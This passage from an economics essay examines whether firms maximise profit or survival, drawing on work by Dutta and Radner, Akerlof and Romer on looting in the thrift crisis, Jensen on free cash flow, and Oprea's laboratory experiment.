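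Only 21% of the players reached the maximum, and 28% lost everything. The average payout was $91. Haghani and Dewey calculated that about 95% would have reached the maximum if they had bet a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads.

The players' typical bet was about 15% of their money, which was not too bold on average, but their bets were erratic. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and some of them bet it on tails. About two-thirds of all the players bet on tails at least once, and betting on tails lowers both expected winnings and the chance of survival.

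In this game, steady bets on heads would have been good for both profit and survival, yet many financially trained people still went broke. Their ruin is therefore weak evidence of what happens to people who maximise expected money. A player who did not know the ceiling might have had some reason to bet heavily, in case it was very high, but that would not justify betting on tails.

### When survival requires a gamble

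So far, taking less risk has made ruin less likely. However, in *Linear Models of Economic Survival under Production Uncertainty*, Majumdar and Radner (1991) studied an investor whose only aim is to survive. They found that in some cases the best policy is to seek risk when the investor's fortune is below a critical level.

Demski gives a small example of how this can happen. Someone at a bus stop needs $5 for the fare and has $2.50. A double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin gives them an even chance of catching the bus, which they would otherwise miss. They should take the bet even if the odds were somewhat against them.

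An investor's equivalent of the bus fare is a bill that comes due however little money is left. In *Economic Survival Under Uncertainty* (1986), a Bell Labs talk, the agent must pay out a constant sum per unit of time and fails when its capital reaches zero. In their 1992 study, Majumdar and Radner give a minimum dividend, debt payments and a small farmer's need for food as examples of such requirements.

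Avoiding risk can ruin a poor investor who has such a bill to pay. *Survival and growth with a liability* divides levels of wealth into a safe region, where the investor can be certain of avoiding ruin, and a danger zone, where they cannot. If the investor must pay £50,000 a year and can earn a guaranteed 5%, the safe region starts at £1 million, because the interest then covers the bill for ever. An investor with £200,000 who takes no risk will run out of money in about four and a half years.

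*Minimizing the Lifetime Shortfall or Shortfall at Death* describes a result by the mathematician Virginia Young about people who want to avoid running out of money before they die. Suppose a retired woman spends £20,000 a year and has a 4% chance of dying each year. She can save or borrow at 2%, or buy shares that return 6% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. If she has £100,000 and keeps it in savings, her chance of outliving her money is 81%. Young's formulas imply that she should borrow about £270,000 and hold about £370,000 in shares, which lowers the chance to 70%. With £900,000, she should hold only about £41,000 in shares.

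The danger comes from her fixed spending. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* also considers people who spend a constant proportion of their wealth. Their wealth never reaches zero, because their spending falls with it, so the paper defines ruin as a fall to a level above zero. *Theory of Dynamic Portfolio Choice for Survival Under Uncertainty* finds the same pattern as Young when an investor must withdraw a minimum amount every period. The best policy ranges from extreme risk-seeking at low wealth to risk aversion at high wealth.

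This explains why Dutta and Radner's firm is cautious near zero. In their model, a firm that aims only to survive picks the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. More variance lowers this ratio when average earnings after compulsory payments are positive, but raises it towards zero when they are negative.

An investor must pay £50,000 a year and can choose between two funds that both return 5% on average, one steady and one volatile. With £600,000, she loses £20,000 a year on average, and the volatile fund gives her a better chance of avoiding ruin. With £2 million, she gains £50,000 a year on average, and the steady fund is safer.

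Dutta and Radner's firm has no compulsory payments, and its owners can go without dividends indefinitely. Even when its capital is almost gone, the firm has a line of business with positive average earnings, so it can expect to recover if it survives the next few losses. Extra variance only makes those losses more dangerous. In *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, Dutta (1991) studied a similar model without compulsory payments and found that an agent who cares only about survival should take the same action at every level of wealth.

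Most real firms have rent, wages and interest to pay, so a firm close to failure may be more like the investor with the fixed bill than like Dutta and Radner's firm. It may then have good reason to gamble, even if its managers care only about its survival and none of the money belongs to lenders. In the early 1970s, Federal Express had about $5,000 left and owed some $24,000 for jet fuel. According to Roger Frock, one of its early executives, its founder Fred Smith took the money to Las Vegas and won about $27,000 at blackjack. Most players lose money at blackjack on average, but keeping the $5,000 in the bank would not have paid for the fuel.

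## Why owners, lenders and managers value the firm's survival differently

Owners, lenders and managers lose different amounts when a firm fails, so how far a firm goes to survive depends on which of them decides. Fred Smith, for example, gambled Federal Express's last $5,000 at blackjack and won. His win mostly benefited the owners, who kept their company. If he had lost, the company's creditors would have borne most of the loss, because they could have claimed the money in a bankruptcy.

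### Why debt can make owners reckless

Unlike the Californian bank shareholders of the 1890s, shareholders in most companies today have limited liability. They can lose what they invested, but the company's creditors cannot pursue them for more.

Suppose a firm must repay its lenders 100 in a year and can choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project will bring in 120. The risky one has an even chance of bringing in 200 or 20.

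| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings | 120 | 110 |
| Average payment to lenders | 100 | 60 |
| Average left for owners | 20 | 50 |
| Chance that the firm fails | 0 | 50% |

The owners would choose the safe project if the firm had no debt, but with the debt they prefer the risky one, because they keep 100 if it succeeds and the lenders bear the shortfall if it fails. The switch costs the lenders 40 and earns the owners 30, so together they lose 10.

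The café's owner turned down a sea wall because it cost too much. In the present case, the safer choice also brings in more money, but owners who maximise their own payouts still reject it.

Jensen and Meckling compared shares in an indebted firm to a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. By repaying the debt, the owners in effect buy the firm back from its lenders, and they will do so only if it is worth more than they owe. This right is worth more when the firm's value might vary more, because its holders profit from a rise and can walk away after a fall. Jensen and Meckling also likened the owners' position to playing poker with borrowed money and little of one's own at stake.

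Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect the owner to choose the risky project, they will pay only 60 for a promise of 100, leaving interest aside. The owner then gets 60 from the lenders and an average of 50 from the project, for a total of 110, but would have got 120 if the lenders could have relied on the safe project. The owner therefore bears the loss of 10, and before borrowing would pay up to 10 to guarantee the safe choice. Once the owner has the lenders' money, the risky project is again more attractive, so the same profit-maximiser can value the firm's survival highly before borrowing and very little afterwards.

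The economist Stewart Myers pointed out that debt can also stop owners from rescuing a firm. Suppose a firm owes 100 but has assets worth only 60, and an investment of 30 would raise their value to 95. The investment is worth more than it costs, but the lenders would receive the whole gain, so the owners would refuse to make it. In the dividend models, which don't include debt, owners would rescue a firm unless new money was extremely expensive to raise, but real owners of indebted firms have less reason to do so.

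### Owners who profit from bankruptcy

An owner who takes the risky project still hopes the firm will survive. But *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes owners who make money by deliberately bankrupting their firms.

In their account, a firm has a true value of V to its owners if they run it properly. The owners can also take money out now, up to a limit, M. They run the firm properly if V is greater than M. If M is greater, they take out M and leave the firm's debts unpaid. They then no longer care about its future earnings, which will go to the creditors.

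Owners may therefore wreck a sound firm for a fairly small gain. Suppose a lender is really worth £5 million. By making bad loans that look profitable at first, its owners can report enough income to pay themselves £8 million. If the loans eventually lose £20 million, the owners are £3 million better off than if they had run the business honestly, and the creditors are £23 million short.

The owners in Akerlof and Romer's basic model prefer bankruptcy, and their plan does not depend on luck because the model has no uncertainty. Dutta and Radner's owners also cause their firm to fail by taking money out, but they would be glad if it lasted longer.

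Looting works only if the owners have limited liability, someone keeps lending to them, and accounting rules let them pay themselves income that the firm has not really earned. Private lenders would normally stop lending or demand safeguards, so Akerlof and Romer expected looting mostly where a government guarantees the debts, as it does with insured bank deposits. If the owners break the law, the expected cost of prosecution reduces M.

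Akerlof and Romer argued that many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, met these conditions in the 1980s. Thrifts took insured deposits and lent money for mortgages. Rising interest rates had made their old mortgages worth much less, and by 1980 the industry as a whole was insolvent by more than $100 billion. The government relaxed the rules instead of paying for the losses. By 1982 it had cut the capital thrifts had to hold from 5% of assets to 3%, and a new thrift could start with as little as 0.15%. It also allowed one person to own a thrift, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders.

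In the "Texas strategy", a thrift lent a property developer enough to cover the full cost of a project, a fee for the developer and the first few years' interest. The thrift then received its own money back as interest and reported it as profit. When the money for interest ran out, the developer could default without having risked anything. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, relied on a group of developers and thrift owners who sold land to one another at ever higher prices to justify larger loans. Some of the buildings thrifts financed in Texas were fit only for demolition.

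The most useful evidence comes from comparing shareholder-owned thrifts with mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors. These depositors were too scattered to control the managers or take money out for themselves. Akerlof and Romer cite Benjamin Esty's finding that 26.8% of shareholder-owned thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of mutuals. They estimate that if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals, the thrift crisis would have cost slightly less than $60 billion in 1993 money, instead of about $140 billion.

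Two economists who commented on the paper, Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw, were not fully convinced. Hall thought the comparison with mutuals pointed towards looting, but complained that the paper had little evidence of how much the owners had taken out. Reckless lending could also come from incompetence. Mankiw doubted that anyone could tell a hopeless loan from a risky one that went wrong. The oil price halved in 1986, and he suggested that if it had doubled, people would have praised the Texan thrift owners for their foresight. He added that an owner who gambles also has good reason to take money out, in case the gamble fails.

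Either gambling or looting could explain the gap in failure rates, since shareholders, unlike depositors, could profit from both. Shareholder-owned thrifts also grew much faster and may have attracted bolder managers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that shareholders gained from endangering their thrifts than that they wanted the thrifts to fail.

### How lenders push back

Lenders receive at most what the firm owes them, so they gain nothing when a project earns more than enough to repay them. They often protect themselves with covenants, which are conditions in a loan agreement that may, for example, restrict dividends or further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling noted that complete protection would require rules for almost every decision the firm makes, and the lenders would then practically be running it.

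Financial covenants are a cheaper solution. They set a threshold for some measure of the firm's health, such as its ratio of debt to earnings, and a breach counts as a default even if the firm has made every payment on time. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) describes these covenants as tripwires. After a breach, lenders have the right to demand their money back, but they usually examine the firm more closely and then either excuse the breach or renegotiate the loan. More than half of the breaches in the study led to no important change.

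The other breaches can change a firm substantially. Ersahin, Irani and Le (2017), in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, linked breaches by American companies to census records of their individual factories and offices. After a breach, firms typically cut their workforce by about five percentage points and closed sites more often. The cuts fell almost entirely on sites that were both risky and unproductive, so the lenders' influence seems to have made these firms more efficient as well as safer.

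Covenants also affect firms that have not breached them. Teoh (2022), in *Anticipating binding constraints*, searched transcripts of companies' calls with investors for signs of worry about future breaches. Firms that showed such worry substantially reduced their investment, new borrowing and payments to shareholders.

It is less clear how often owners gamble with their lenders' money. The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller thought the conflict was probably unimportant in practice, because an investment that makes a firm more valuable usually helps both lenders and shareholders. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle the matter.

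Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, looked for evidence that owners gamble when their firm is deep in debt, using the accounts of 184 oil and gas firms. These firms could drill exploratory wells, of which 26% failed, or development wells, of which 4% did. The share of investment going to exploratory wells was 21.6% lower when a firm's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, whereas gambling would have raised it. Firms also became more cautious in the years before a bankruptcy.

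The reduction was greatest among firms with bank loans and strict financial covenants, even though the banks had not explicitly limited exploration. Gilje concluded that in the average firm, pressure from lenders outweighs the temptation to gamble. His study covered only one industry, though, and Ersahin and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Assaf Eisdorfer which found that financially distressed American firms took more risk.

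Lenders have since given up some control over borrowers. Griffin and colleagues found that the share of American listed companies reporting a covenant breach fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. Most of the fall came from fewer breaches by healthy firms. But the share of distressed firms that breached a covenant also fell, from more than 70% to about 50%, so lenders now get fewer chances to step in before a bankruptcy.

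Lenders want to be repaid, which is not always the same as wanting the firm to survive. Ebsim, Lian and colleagues (2026) model creditors who gain control after a breach and use it to maximise the value of their own claims. Suppose our firm owes 100 and can either sell everything today for 100 or carry on, with an even chance of being worth 150 or 70. Carrying on is worth 110 on average, but the lenders would get only 85 of that, so they would rather close the firm and collect their 100.

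Owners are more careful when failure would make them lose something valuable that they cannot sell beforehand. Suppose the firm in the first example holds a licence that it would lose if it failed to pay its debt. The firm is certain to keep the licence if it chooses the safe project, but has only a 50% chance of keeping it if it chooses the risky one. Leaving the licence aside, the owners gain 30 by choosing the risky project over the safe one, so they will choose the safe one if the licence is worth more than 60 to them.

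The right to run a thrift was once valuable in itself, because the government limited competition by capping the interest thrifts could pay depositors. A 1982 law removed the caps. According to Akerlof and Romer, this destroyed the last of that value, which had helped to deter looting.

### Managers have only one firm to lose

Suppose 100 firms can each take a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the firm's value and a 40% chance of destroying it. An investor with £1,000 in each firm wants all of them to accept. If the results are independent, her £100,000 will grow to £120,000 on average, and she has only about a 2% chance of ending with less than she invested. Each of the 100 chief executives, however, faces a 40% chance of losing their job. Recessions hurt many firms at once, so real investors get less protection than this, but they still get far more than managers do.

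In *The Investment, Financing and Control of the Firm*, Chamberlain and Gordon (1991) built a theory of the firm on this difference. Investors can look after their own long-run survival by managing their personal wealth, so a firm serves them best by maximising the value of its shares. The people who control the firm do better by maximising its chance of long-run survival. Chamberlain and Gordon suggested that maximising the firm's chance of survival might also be good for the public.

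The thrift crisis offers some support for that suggestion. Akerlof and Romer mention thrifts with many small shareholders, where the managers wanted to keep their jobs and reputations. These managers did not loot their thrifts, although looting would have made the shareholders much more money at the taxpayer's expense.

Managers who want their firm to last still need it to make money. In Chamberlain's (1996) model, in *The investment decisions of individuals and firms*, a high chance of long-run survival requires net worth to grow quickly on average. *Capitalism's Growth Imperative* similarly concludes that a firm that aims only to keep its capital constant is practically certain to go bankrupt eventually. Under Dutta and Radner's survival formula, a firm that pays out exactly its average earnings has no chance of lasting for ever. Survival-minded managers therefore pursue profit as a means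 to survival, whereas the weak claim treats survival as a means to profit, and they try to keep as much of that profit as they can in the firm.

If a firm has no good use for its spare cash, its owners would rather have the money themselves. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines "free cash flow" as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth its cost. Managers have reason to keep this cash because it gives them more to control and spares them from having to ask investors for money and answer their questions. A larger firm also tends to pay its managers more and has more senior posts to offer their subordinates.

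Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies made enormous profits. But consumption fell, and the industry needed to shrink. The companies kept exploring, although their discoveries were worth only an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar they spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen counted such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

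Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can break a promise to pay dividends, but if they miss an interest payment, lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Shareholders may therefore want their firm to borrow heavily and hand them the proceeds, even though this makes the firm more likely to fail. Jensen reported that share prices rose an average of 21.9% over two days when firms issued debt in exchange for their own shares, and fell 9.9% when firms did the opposite. Part of the gain comes from lower taxes, since firms can deduct interest from taxable profits, but Jensen argued that taxes do not explain all of it.

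He acknowledged that firms with very high debts had not yet been through another recession. Their record soon worsened. Akerlof and Romer cite figures showing that defaults on junk bonds, the high-risk debt that financed many takeovers of the time, rose from about $5 billion in 1988 to $22 billion in 1990.

Jensen's evidence shows that managers and owners disagree about cash, but it is weaker evidence that managers were trying to keep their firms alive. Spending cash on a failing office-equipment business does not make a firm safer, as keeping it in the bank would. Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, which Jensen cites, found that managers sought to maximise their spending power. More spending power would help a firm survive, but it would also suit a manager who just wanted to run a bigger firm.

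Some retained cash also funds projects that shareholders might be too impatient to finance. *Controlling the Market for Corporate Control* stresses that American managers used their companies' earnings to finance innovation, and asks whether the loss of this committed finance contributed to the country's industrial decline. Jensen's definition exempts worthwhile projects, but outsiders often cannot tell in advance which projects are worthwhile.

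### Paying managers to close the firm

Managers who close a firm lose their own jobs, so they may keep it open after it stops being worthwhile for the owners. A large shareholding can give them a reason to close it. Suppose a chief executive expects to earn £500,000 a year for five more years, and would earn £200,000 a year elsewhere. Closing the firm would cost him £1.5 million, without discounting later years. If a liquidation raised the share price by 12%, roughly the average gain in the American study by Hite, Owers and Rogers, he would need to own £12.5 million of shares to break even.

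Mehran and colleagues studied 30 liquidations and found that chief executives' pay and shareholdings influenced the decision to liquidate. Few of the top executives went on to comparable jobs, but at least 41% of the chief executives who "downsized" were better off. Firms were also more likely to liquidate if they had more outsiders on the board or if someone outside the firm had tried to take control.

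Other studies also link voluntary liquidation to insider ownership. Fleming and Moon found that firms were more likely to liquidate if they had high insider ownership, little debt, or pressure from a possible takeover. Erwin found that directors of liquidating firms owned more of the shares than directors of similar firms, and that the share price rose more on the announcement when directors held a larger stake. But insiders and members of the founding family dominated the boards in Erwin's sample, which is hard to reconcile with Mehran and colleagues' finding about outsiders.

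A large shareholding may not be the only reason these managers agreed to close. A founder near retirement often owns many shares but also has little career left to lose. Fear of losing a job is not the only source of caution either, since some people in laboratory experiments take less risk than would maximise profit even when no job is at stake.

### When owners gain from cautious managers

Managers who care about the firm's survival may still make its owners richer, because other people offer better terms to a firm they expect to last. An engineer is more willing to spend two years mastering a system that only one firm uses if that firm will probably still exist in ten years. A supplier may build a factory next to the firm for the same reason. Jensen and Meckling note that a sale often leaves the seller with continuing obligations to the buyer, for instance if the product is faulty. A ten-year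 guarantee is worth little to the buyer if the firm may close within three years.

These benefits can change what a profit-maximiser should spend on safety. For example, a firm that earns 10 a year, has no liquidation value and faces a hazard rate of 5% is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5%. Its owners would pay at most 3 a year to cut the hazard rate to 2%, so they would refuse if this cost 4. But if the safer firm could also charge its customers more and hire staff for less, adding 2 a year to its earnings, it would be worth about 114 even after paying the 4, and the owners should accept.

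Owners could in principle work this out and choose safety for the sake of profit, but they cannot easily commit to it. Once the engineer has learned the system, the owners may gain by selling the firm or taking a large gamble, just as a borrower may gain by switching to the risky project once the loan has arrived. Lenders can write covenants against this, but employees and customers seldom can. A manager known to hate shutting down operations makes a promise of safety easier to believe, so owners may do well to hire someone who does not fully share their aims.

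The value of these better terms depends on the business. They matter a great deal to a company that sells jet engines with twenty years of servicing, and hardly at all to a quarry that sells stone for cash. They don't justify keeping a firm going when closing it would pay the owners more than the terms are worth, but a manager who wants the firm to survive for its own sake may keep it going anyway.

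## Whether competition favours profit-maximisers, and what people choose in an experiment

Many economists would expect competition to remove a firm whose manager keeps it going for its own sake. Rivals that earn more from the same resources can expand, cut prices and attract investors, until only profit-maximising firms remain. This market selection argument supports the outcome claim. Dutta and Radner call it the leading defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

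### What Alchian and Friedman argued

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that, when the future is uncertain, it makes no sense to ask which of a firm's possible actions maximises profit. Each action could lead to a range of profits, the ranges overlap, and one action may offer a higher average but a wider spread than another. He also rejected ranking actions by their average profit, as a risk-neutral owner would, because this ignores the spread.

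He therefore looked at what happens to firms instead of what they intend. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether through reasoning or luck. He wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs.

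In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of fuel, even though no driver chose the road for its petrol stations.

Luck can also help a firm survive for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. Roughly a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years, and around ten after a thousand. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started out with it.

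In 1953 Friedman went further, arguing that firms generally behave as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. A firm might actually decide by habit or chance. But in the passages that Dutta and Radner quote, Friedman says it will prosper and expand when its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser, and will otherwise lose resources unless outsiders keep supplying more.

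Alchian's argument implies only that the surviving firms made profits, while Friedman's implies that they came close to maximising them. If every bakery in a town wastes a tenth of its flour, they may all still make a profit and survive, though none is maximising profit. Alchian knew that perfect competition would remove the difference between making a profit and maximising it, but he called the assumption of perfect competition very implausible.

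Later accounts often link survival more closely to profit maximisation than Alchian did. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* credits him with the view that surviving firms came close to maximising profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress his point that firms cannot really operate as rational maximisers, but add that economists can still model them as if they did. Alchian was more guarded because competition can select only from the actions that firms try, which may not include the best one.

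Neither Alchian nor Friedman dealt with a firm that earns good profits and fails because its owners withdraw them.

### How a firm that does not maximise profit finds investors

Dutta and Radner proved that a firm that maximises its payouts is certain to fail. Friedman could have replied that nobody would finance any other kind of firm, so they added a market in which entrepreneurs compete for investors' money.

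In their model, starting a firm costs a sum k, which nobody can recover, and the firm also needs some opening cash, y. If V(y) is the most its payouts could be worth, the highest return it can offer on each pound invested is:

R* = the largest value of V(y)/(k + y) for any y

Investors can get a return of g elsewhere in the market. If a firm's R* is exactly g, its entrepreneur must maximise profit to raise any money. If R* is higher than g, the entrepreneur can make less than the maximum profit and still offer investors g.

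For example, if the firm that earns £1 million a year on average, with owners who discount at 5%, costs £5.3 million to set up, its best opening balance is £4 million. The expected present value of its payouts is then £14.9 million, or about £1.60 for each pound invested. If investors can get only £1.20 per pound elsewhere, they will accept three-quarters of the payouts, and the entrepreneur can keep the rest.

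Dutta and Radner describe an entrepreneur who leaves that quarter in the firm. He runs the business as a profit-maximiser would and pays investors their share of every dividend, but takes nothing for himself. He also tracks how much capital a profit-maximising firm would have had. When that firm would have failed, his own still has the money he did not withdraw. From then on, it pays out a steady sum below its average earnings, so it has a chance of lasting for ever.

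If the profit-maximising firm has paid £80 million in dividends by the day it fails, the cautious entrepreneur's firm still has £20 million that day. If the cautious firm then pays out £0.5 million a year, its chance of never failing is more than 99%. If the profit-maximising firm has paid only £8 million, the cautious firm has £2 million left and a 39% chance of never failing. There is also a 12% chance that both firms fail because early losses use up the opening £4 million before either pays a dividend.

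Investors earn no less than the market return, so the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of caution. In this example, he would go without income for about 110 years on average, which no real founder would do. Dutta and Radner use the policy only to prove that a firm can satisfy investors and still have a chance of lasting for ever, and they say many other policies would work too. They did not find the policy that gives the best chance of survival while still paying investors the market return.

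Entrepreneurs have this freedom only if the market return is below the highest R*. This happens when firms differ in productivity, so that the best ones cannot absorb all the money on offer. Dutta and Radner consider this the normal situation. If there were enough equally good firms to absorb it all, competition would push the market return up to the highest R*, and only profit-maximisers would get money, though they would still fail eventually.

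### Why profit-maximisers become a small share of the survivors

Suppose a similar group of new firms starts every year, and each group includes some profit-maximisers and, on average, at least a few firms that will never fail. The number of firms that never fail grows without limit. Profit-maximisers also keep starting, but they keep failing too, so their number settles at about the number that start each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. Their share of surviving firms therefore tends towards zero.

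Firms that never fail can take a very long time to become as numerous as profit-maximisers. Suppose 100 profit-maximising firms start each year and last 121 years on average, as the example firm does when it starts at its barrier. There will eventually be about 12,100 of them. If one firm that never fails also starts each year, firms of that kind will take about 12,100 years to reach the same number. If ten start each year, they will take about 1,200 years.

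Impatient owners make the process much faster. If they discount at 20%, their firms last only 6.5 years on average and number about 650. The other firms, growing by ten a year, could match that number in 65 years. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which firms last longest than to which kind is most common in a market today.

Dutta and Radner identify one case in which the market selection argument holds. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and any number of times, investors could put all their money into copies run for maximum profit, and no other entrepreneur would get funding. But if copying takes any time, some firms have a temporary advantage, and their entrepreneurs do not have to maximise profit.

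The exception also depends on set-up costs. Without them, a firm offers its highest return on the first pound of capital. Even the best firms would take almost no money at that return, so investors with more to place would have to accept a lower one.

In this model, firms compete for investors but not for customers. Dutta and Radner mention preliminary work suggesting that, under competition for customers, profit-maximisers are neither guaranteed to outlast other firms nor certain to fail.

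### When selection does favour profit-maximisers

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached the opposite conclusion using a model in which firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or invest in anything else. In every period, the owner receives the firm's revenue, spends some of it on consumption, and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Nothing is uncertain, and owners foresee future prices correctly. Firms have constant returns, so one that doubles its inputs can double its output. A profit-maximising firm earns the most revenue possible from what it spends on inputs, and other firms may earn less.

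Suppose one firm turns every £1 of inputs into £1.10 of revenue and another into £1.05, and both owners reinvest 95% of their revenue. If the firms start with equal capital, the less efficient one will have less than 1% of the other's capital after 100 periods. Its share of the market's capital shrinks towards zero, although it does not go bankrupt.

This result requires the two owners to be equally patient. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value of a benefit next period as a fraction of its value now. In Blume and Easley's theorem, a firm's survival depends on its return multiplied by its owner's discount factor. If the less efficient firm's owner has a discount factor of 0.96, the product is 0.96 × 1.05, or about 1.01. If the more efficient firm's owner has a discount factor of 0.90, the product is 0.99. The patient owner will eventually drive out the profit-maximiser,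 who spends too much of the firm's revenue.

| | Blume and Easley | Dutta and Radner |
|---|---|---|
| What profit-maximisers maximise | Revenue from a given amount of capital | The expected present value of payouts |
| Risk | None | Earnings fluctuate at random |
| Return on extra capital | Constant | Eventually less than owners could earn elsewhere |
| Source of capital | Retained earnings only | Investors at the start, then retained earnings |
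| What it means to drop out | A share of capital that shrinks towards zero | Capital that reaches zero |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of profit. Blume and Easley's profit-maximisers make the best use of the money inside the firm, and how much their owners take out is a separate decision. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximisers also choose the payouts, and fail because of them. Dutta and Radner make a similar point about the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who treated profit as earnings in their evolutionary theory of firms. Dutta and Radner accept that the market must select profit-maximisers in a fully rational version of that theory.

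The other assumptions also matter. Without risk, no firm can have a run of bad luck, and with constant returns, owners never reach a level of capital above which they should withdraw everything. But the two results are compatible, because an efficient firm whose owners withdraw little does well in both models, and Dutta and Radner's cautious entrepreneur runs such a firm.

When Blume and Easley added a capital market to their model, the selection argument became weaker. If all investors judge firms correctly, badly run firms never raise any money, so competition has none to remove. If investors disagree, some will back badly run firms. Friedman expected these investors' losses to stop this, but Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors' wealth grows and they go on financing such firms indefinitely.

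Even without a capital market, selection may not lead to the efficient economy described in textbooks. As the more profitable firms expand, they change prices, and other firms can then become the most profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, prices and output never settle, although only profit-maximisers keep any capital in the long run.

### Counting firms and counting money

Whether profit-maximisers win can also depend on whether we count firms or money. *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001) models two groups of agents who meet at random and can go bankrupt in any encounter. Members of one group maximise their expected profit from each encounter, while those in the other maximise their chance of surviving it. The groups are otherwise identical.

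Neither group disappears in the long run. The survival-seekers always make up more than half of the agents, and can make up nearly all of them. But the profit-maximisers hold at least half of the wealth, and their share can approach 100%.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose each group starts with 100 agents who have £100 each. The profit-maximisers repeatedly stake everything on an even-odds bet that they have a 60% chance of winning, and the survival-seekers never bet. After two rounds, about 36 profit-maximisers will remain, with £400 each. They make up 26% of the surviving agents but have 59% of the money. If the betting continued, the last profit-maximiser would eventually go broke too, whereas in Dutta and Sundaram's model the group persists.

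This model counts against the outcome claim if that claim is about which agents last. But a prediction about prices or investment depends more on which firms hold the money than on the number of firms. Friedman's assumption could therefore describe a market well even if most of its firms were run for survival.

### What people did with a firm of their own

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Ryan Oprea tested Dutta and Radner's model in a laboratory to see what people would do when the most profitable policy was also dangerous.

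In each period of the experiment, a participant controlled an account that started with 40 points of cash. Five times a second, the balance moved up or down by a fixed amount, with a slightly better chance of going up. Participants set a barrier at the start, and the computer paid out any cash above it. If the balance fell to zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the period. Each period also had a small, constant probability of ending at any moment, which works like a discount rate because any cash left in the account was then lost. Participants earned money only from the cash paid out, at 5 cents for each point above 30, and kept those earnings even if the account went bankrupt.

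According to Oprea (2014), in *Supplement to “Survival Versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”*, the most profitable barrier in the main experiment was 7 points in both settings. An account with that barrier had only a 15% chance of avoiding bankruptcy until the period ended in the low-survival setting, but would usually avoid it in the high-survival setting.

Participants in the high-survival setting moved clearly towards the most profitable barrier as they gained experience. In the low-survival setting, they persistently kept far too much cash in their accounts, apparently to improve their chances of survival. Almost nobody in that setting had an average barrier below the most profitable one.

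In one of several variations, Oprea had 23 people set a single barrier for four separate accounts, while 11 others controlled one account on the same terms. The best barrier was 10.84, which gave each account a 33% chance of surviving and four accounts about an 80% chance that at least one would survive. Oprea expected having four accounts to make bankruptcy feel less personal and to help people learn. But by the last few of the 50 periods, the median barrier was still 23 for people with four accounts and 24.5 for those with one.

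Another 159 people, in five settings, could change their barrier during a period. In two high-survival settings, median choices settled close to the best barriers, which were about 11 and 22. In two low-survival settings with almost the same two best barriers, people chose much higher barriers, which were similar in both settings. They therefore seem to have responded to profit when survival was easy and largely ignored it when survival was hard. The difference remained after sixty periods of practice.

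Risk aversion does not explain these people's choices, because it would have led them to keep less cash in the account. Cash in the account could be lost through bankruptcy or when the period ended, while cash they had withdrawn was theirs for good. An extremely cautious person would set the barrier at zero and take all 40 points immediately, which guarantees both bankruptcy and a known income. In Oprea's calculations for the main low-survival setting, the best barrier fell from 7 to 6, 4, 2 and finally 0 as he assumed greater aversion to risk. The median participant could have earned more on average, with less uncertainty, by keeping less cash.

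Oprea suggests that participants mistook survival for earnings. Boredom is another possible explanation when participants can change their barriers during a period, because bankruptcy leaves them with nothing to do until the next one. It cannot explain the results of the main experiment, in which participants made no decisions after a period started, whether or not they went bankrupt.

Incentives may partly explain the result, because people in the low-survival setting had less to gain by setting the barrier correctly. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, someone who set it at 24.5 instead of about 11 would lose only 5 or 6 points a period in that setting, compared with roughly 11 in the high-survival one. But Oprea found that a bankruptcy affected the barrier people chose next, even after he allowed for how much they had withdrawn, which suggests that they cared about survival itself.

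The experiment is good evidence that some people will give up money to keep a firm in business, even when nothing else depends on its survival. It is weaker evidence about experienced owners, who have much more at stake. Bankruptcy tends to be expensive outside the laboratory, so a habit of avoiding it may serve people well there.

### Two reasons why survivors look cautious

If most long-lived firms hold large reserves, their owners may have chosen to put survival first. But firms with small reserves may also have failed more often, so the firms that remain look cautious.

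This second process can occur even if no owner values survival for its own sake. Suppose 1,000 firms have the same earnings as the example firm, and all their owners maximise profit. Half of the owners discount at 20% and keep a barrier of £3.6 million, while the other half discount at 5% and keep a barrier of £8.4 million. If every firm starts at its barrier, almost 400 of the patient owners' firms will still exist after thirty years, but only three or four of the others. Nearly every survivor will have a large reserve, although its owners wanted only money and were willing to wait for it.

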